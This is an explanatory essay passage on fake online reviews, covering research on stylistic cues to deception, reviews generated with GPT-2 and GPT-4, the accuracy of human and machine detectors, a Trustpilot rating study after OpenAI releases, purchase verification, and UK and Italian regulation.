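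Many of those experiments had found cues. The most common ones suggested that deceptive writing is emotional, sounds certain, lacks detail and avoids the first person. All four would suit a writer who wants to persuade and has no experience to describe. But a reviewer who never visited a restaurant might either avoid "I" because they had nothing to recount, or use it more often to suggest a visit. Five studies linked deception to more first-person pronouns and four linked it to fewer. In one team's first experiment, deceivers wrote longer, simpler messages. In its second, they wrote shorter, more complex ones, although that result was not statistically significant.

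Gröndahl and Asokan concluded that stylistic cues to deception mostly reflect the subject matter of each text collection. They allowed that fake reviews might have cues of their own, but these would not help detect fake news. A literature review also can't rule out an undiscovered general trace. They advised comparing the content of suspect texts with that of other texts instead of searching for a style that signals deception.

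Gröndahl and Asokan's definition of deception helps to explain why style is a poor guide to whether a text is deceptive. A writer deceives by trying to make a reader believe something the writer thinks is false, which the text need not state. Someone who writes "This hotel is excellent!" without having stayed there may sincerely think it is. The writer deceives by implying a stay, which Gröndahl and Asokan call "deception of authority", and nothing in the sentence reveals that the stay never happened.

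The 2018 detector tested only whether a machine wrote a review, not whether the review was honest, because the word and punctuation counts it used depend on the generator. At the time the difference hardly mattered, because few people other than attackers had reason to build a review generator. Now a diner can ask a chatbot to tidy up an honest account, while paid writers still produce fakes by hand, so even a perfect detector of machine-written text would flag the honest review and miss the handwritten fakes. Osborne (2026), in *Five Stars Only*, describes black markets for Amazon and Google reviews that operate openly, often through Facebook, where sellers offer free products or commissions for five-star reviews.

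### Readers and newer generators

The 2018 attack required the attacker to build and train a translation network. *Generating Sentiment-Preserving Fake Online Reviews Using Neural Language Models* (Adelani, Mai and colleagues, 2019) showed that an attacker could start instead from GPT-2, a general language model that OpenAI had already trained on text from millions of web pages. OpenAI was then withholding the larger versions to prevent misuse, so the team used the smallest. They trained it further on Amazon or Yelp reviews, gave it a real review to start from, and used a second program to discard outputs that had switched from praise to complaint or the reverse, which removed about a third of them.

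This method required less expertise but more time. The extra training took five days on the Yelp reviews, compared with 9.6 hours for all of the 2018 generator's training. The attacker also had less control over the topic, because the model received only the restaurant details mentioned in the starting review. When Adelani and colleagues showed 80 volunteers sets of four short reviews, one of them real, the volunteers picked the real one more or less at random.

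With GPT-4, an attacker needed only written instructions. In two experiments reported in *The Turing test of online reviews*, Kovács (2024) paid participants for correct answers, but they still could not tell machine-written restaurant reviews from human ones. They mistook GPT-4's reviews for human ones more often than the reverse. Younger participants did somewhat better, while education and expertise in AI made no difference. In a pilot study, people had recognised human reviews by their typos and odd spellings, so Kovács had GPT-4 include some. The 2018 team had added mistakes to its reviews for much the same reason.

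*Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (Meng, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) found that people told real product reviews from fake ones with 50.8% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Workers in the first 2018 test had been right 56% of the time, which was already close to chance. Participants in the 2025 study were too suspicious of positive reviews and too ready to believe fake negative ones, which suggests that an attacker would find it easier to damage a competitor than to praise a customer.

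### Detectors and unfamiliar generators

Meng and colleagues also asked language models to judge the reviews. The models did no better than people, and some did worse. The models tended to accept reviews as real and relied on superficial features such as length. This weakness could affect shoppers who never open a review site, because many now ask chatbots for recommendations. Business Quarter's *AI discovery increases scrutiny of review integrity* (2026) reports on a study, done for the review site Trustpilot, of 804,491 AI-generated answers about brands. The answers cited Trustpilot at least twice as often as any other review site.

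Meng and colleagues' subtitle calls fake reviews "indistinguishable to humans and machines", which is too broad. A general-purpose model asked about a review has not necessarily learned from labelled real and fake reviews, as a trained classifier has. But even trained classifiers failed on unfamiliar fakes in the 2018 transfer test, and ready-made detectors later had similar trouble. Adelani and colleagues found three of these detectors better than people at spotting the team's GPT-2 reviews but "far from perfect", and the detectors that Kovács tried failed to detect GPT-4's restaurant reviews.

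Mao, Wei and colleagues (2025) tackled this problem in *A General Method for Detecting Information Generated by Large Language Models*. They trained a classifier to favour features that machine-written texts share whatever the model or subject. Their data covered five language models and five kinds of text, including reviews and news. They tested the classifier on each of the 25 pairings of model and kind of text, each time after leaving both out of the training data. For example, they tested it on news articles by GPT-4o after training it without any news or any text by GPT-4o.

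Mao and colleagues measured performance mainly by AUC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen machine-written text higher than a randomly chosen human one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The new classifier averaged 0.888, and the best of eight rivals averaged 0.840. They then collected 1,000 human-written Yelp reviews and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro continue from the first 30 words of each to produce a fake counterpart. The classifier's training data included reviews but none from Gemini, and it again did better than the strongest rivals.

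Detectors can therefore work better on new generators than the 2018 transfer test suggested, probably in part because these were trained on text from several generators. They are still too inaccurate to be used alone on a review site. The new classifier's average F-score for machine-written text was 0.826 in tests where a quarter of the texts were machine-written. If its precision and recall were equal, it wrongly flagged about 6% of human texts. At that rate, on a site where 1% of reviews were machine-written, only about one flag in eight would be correct.

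Short reviews make the task harder. The average Trustpilot review is 33 words long, barely longer than the opening that Gemini received. Mao and colleagues also acknowledge that their classifier only sorts texts into human-written and machine-written, and they leave distinguishing malicious uses from proofreading to future work.

### Signs of use on Trustpilot

In all these tests, researchers made the fakes themselves. *The Role of AI in Online Reviews* (Lerman, Rigbi and Dover, 2026) looked for machine-written reviews in actual use, analysing 13.8 million Trustpilot reviews from 2023 and 2024. It examined what happened to ratings around ten dates on which OpenAI released a model, cut its prices or did both, and did not try to classify individual reviews.

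About 60% of the reviews were verified, which means that Trustpilot had linked them to a confirmed transaction or experience. Lerman and colleagues assumed that fraudsters would find these much harder to fake with a language model, so verified reviews could show how ratings would have changed anyway. They compared the seven days before each date with the seven days after:

effect = (unverified after − unverified before) − (verified after − verified before)

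Subtracting the second change removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as a holiday. The comparison used 2.8 million reviews of about 72,000 companies and adjusted for lasting differences between companies.

After OpenAI's announcements, the average rating in unverified reviews fell by 0.017 stars relative to verified ones. The share of one-star reviews rose by 0.34 percentage points and the share of five-star reviews fell by 0.46 points. The change was greatest three to five days after an announcement. Lerman and colleagues think firms were using language models to attack competitors more than to promote themselves. They suggest attacks are safer, because a fake five-star review points to the business that benefits. Meng and colleagues found that readers trusted fake negative reviews, which would give firms another reason to attack.

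The evidence for this is indirect, since Lerman and colleagues did not identify any machine-written reviews or anyone who posted one. They had expected such reviews to make a company's reviews more alike, but found no change in similarity. That test could easily miss a few fakes among many genuine reviews, so it counts only slightly against their interpretation.

A more serious difficulty is that Lerman and colleagues found a change in the mix of ratings without a reliable rise in the number of reviews. The share of one-star reviews can rise because more of them appear or because fewer five-star reviews do. Trustpilot could have reduced the number of five-star reviews by removing more fake praise, and the dataset contains only reviews that survived its filter. Lerman and colleagues consider this unlikely because the site would have had to respond within days. They also found the largest effects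 among the companies with the fewest and the most reviews, which a uniform change in filtering would not produce. They concede that they can't exclude a more selective change.

The analysis also uses only ten dates, which are the same for every company, so an unrelated event that affected unverified reviews in one of those weeks could look like a response to OpenAI. But significant changes followed each of three releases, in May, July and September 2024, so a single coincidence is unlikely to explain the whole result.

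The study is also relevant to the 2018 team's argument that automation makes fake reviews cheap. The effect appeared after the four dates on which OpenAI only released new models, but Lerman and colleagues found no significant effect when they pooled the four dates with only price cuts. In March 2023 OpenAI already charged only $0.002 per 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words), so the text of an average Trustpilot review cost about a hundredth of a cent. Further cuts would have saved an attacker almost nothing, so the result doesn't show that cost matters little.

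New model releases and price cuts also overlap. GPT-4o mini counts as a new model, but its input tokens also cost 3% as much as GPT-4o's had at launch two months earlier. One of the price cuts, on 1 March 2023, came when OpenAI first offered ChatGPT's model to outside developers, and ratings shifted after that date too. The results are therefore compatible with the 2018 argument. Once text costs almost nothing, attackers are likely to be limited mainly by the quality of the reviews and the supply of accounts.

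### Accounts and purchases

Lerman and colleagues also found that after new models came out, it became more common for a company to receive between 20 and 99 unverified reviews in one day. If machines wrote those reviews, the people posting them did not spread them out, and a site can detect such bursts however well the reviews are written.

Trustpilot's software looks for unusual or coordinated activity of this kind. The company removed 7.8 million fake reviews in 2025, up from 4.5 million in 2024, according to NewsIreland.EU's *Trustpilot removes 7.8 million fake reviews* (2026). That was 11% of the 70 million reviews it received, whereas Lerman and colleagues put the usual share in earlier years at about 6%. Business Quarter reports that automated detection accounted for 91% of the 2025 removals. Trustpilot warns that "bad actors" are using AI to expand their operations, but the totals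 don't show how many of the removed reviews were machine-written, or whether fakes became more common or Trustpilot became better at finding them. The totals also exclude the fakes it missed.

An undercover investigation by the British consumer organisation Which? gives some idea of the fake reviews that get past platforms' checks. One of the fake reviewers it found had also given five stars to a business that already carried a Trustpilot warning for misleading behaviour. That business still had a score of 4.9 from 974 reviews, and 91% of its five-star ratings came from people who had reviewed nothing else.

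This partly supports the 2018 team's assumption that an attacker can defeat checks on account history by opening enough accounts, since an account that posts once has no history to check. But the business's own review history can still be checked, and a long run of five-star ratings from single-use accounts is suspicious whatever the text. An attacker would have to give each account a plausible record of other reviews to avoid that pattern, which takes more work than generating text.

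It is hard to measure how much behavioural signals help detect fake reviews. Mukherjee and colleagues predicted the decisions of Yelp's filter much better once they used reviewers' behaviour. But if the filter uses behaviour, a classifier that also uses it will agree with the filter more often, whether or not the filter is right. The reviews they studied also date from long before anyone could buy fluent machine-written text, so the result can't show how well behaviour exposes an attacker who uses a language model.

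Purchase verification relies on proof of payment, which a language model can't supply, rather than on the text or the account's habits. Meng and colleagues conclude that any review system without trustworthy verification is now open to "mechanised fraud". However, the sellers in Osborne's account who give away products in return for five stars could still get around the check by refunding customers after a real purchase.

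Requiring verification can also exclude honest reviewers. Even before OpenAI's announcements, unverified reviews on Trustpilot averaged about one star lower than verified reviews of the same company. Lerman and colleagues suggest that unhappy customers may prefer to stay anonymous and that businesses may encourage satisfied ones to leave verified reviews, so the gap need not be due to fraud. A site that dropped all unverified reviews would probably lose many genuine complaints along with the fakes. Restaurant reviews are also hard to verify, because diners usually pay the restaurant directly and the review site has no record of the meal.

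UK rules that took effect in April 2025 require businesses that publish reviews to take reasonable and proportionate steps to prevent and remove prohibited ones, including fakes and reviews that conceal a commercial incentive, Business Quarter reports. The duty applies to specialist review sites and to other companies that publish customer feedback. A 2023 UK government study, which Meng and colleagues cite, defined a fake review as one that does not reflect a genuine experience and is designed to mislead. That definition covers reviews invented by paid writers but not honest accounts that diners polished with a chatbot. In March 2026 Italy's competition authority fined Trustpilot €4 million after investigating whether its reviews were authentic and representative. Trustpilot disputes the findings and said it would appeal.
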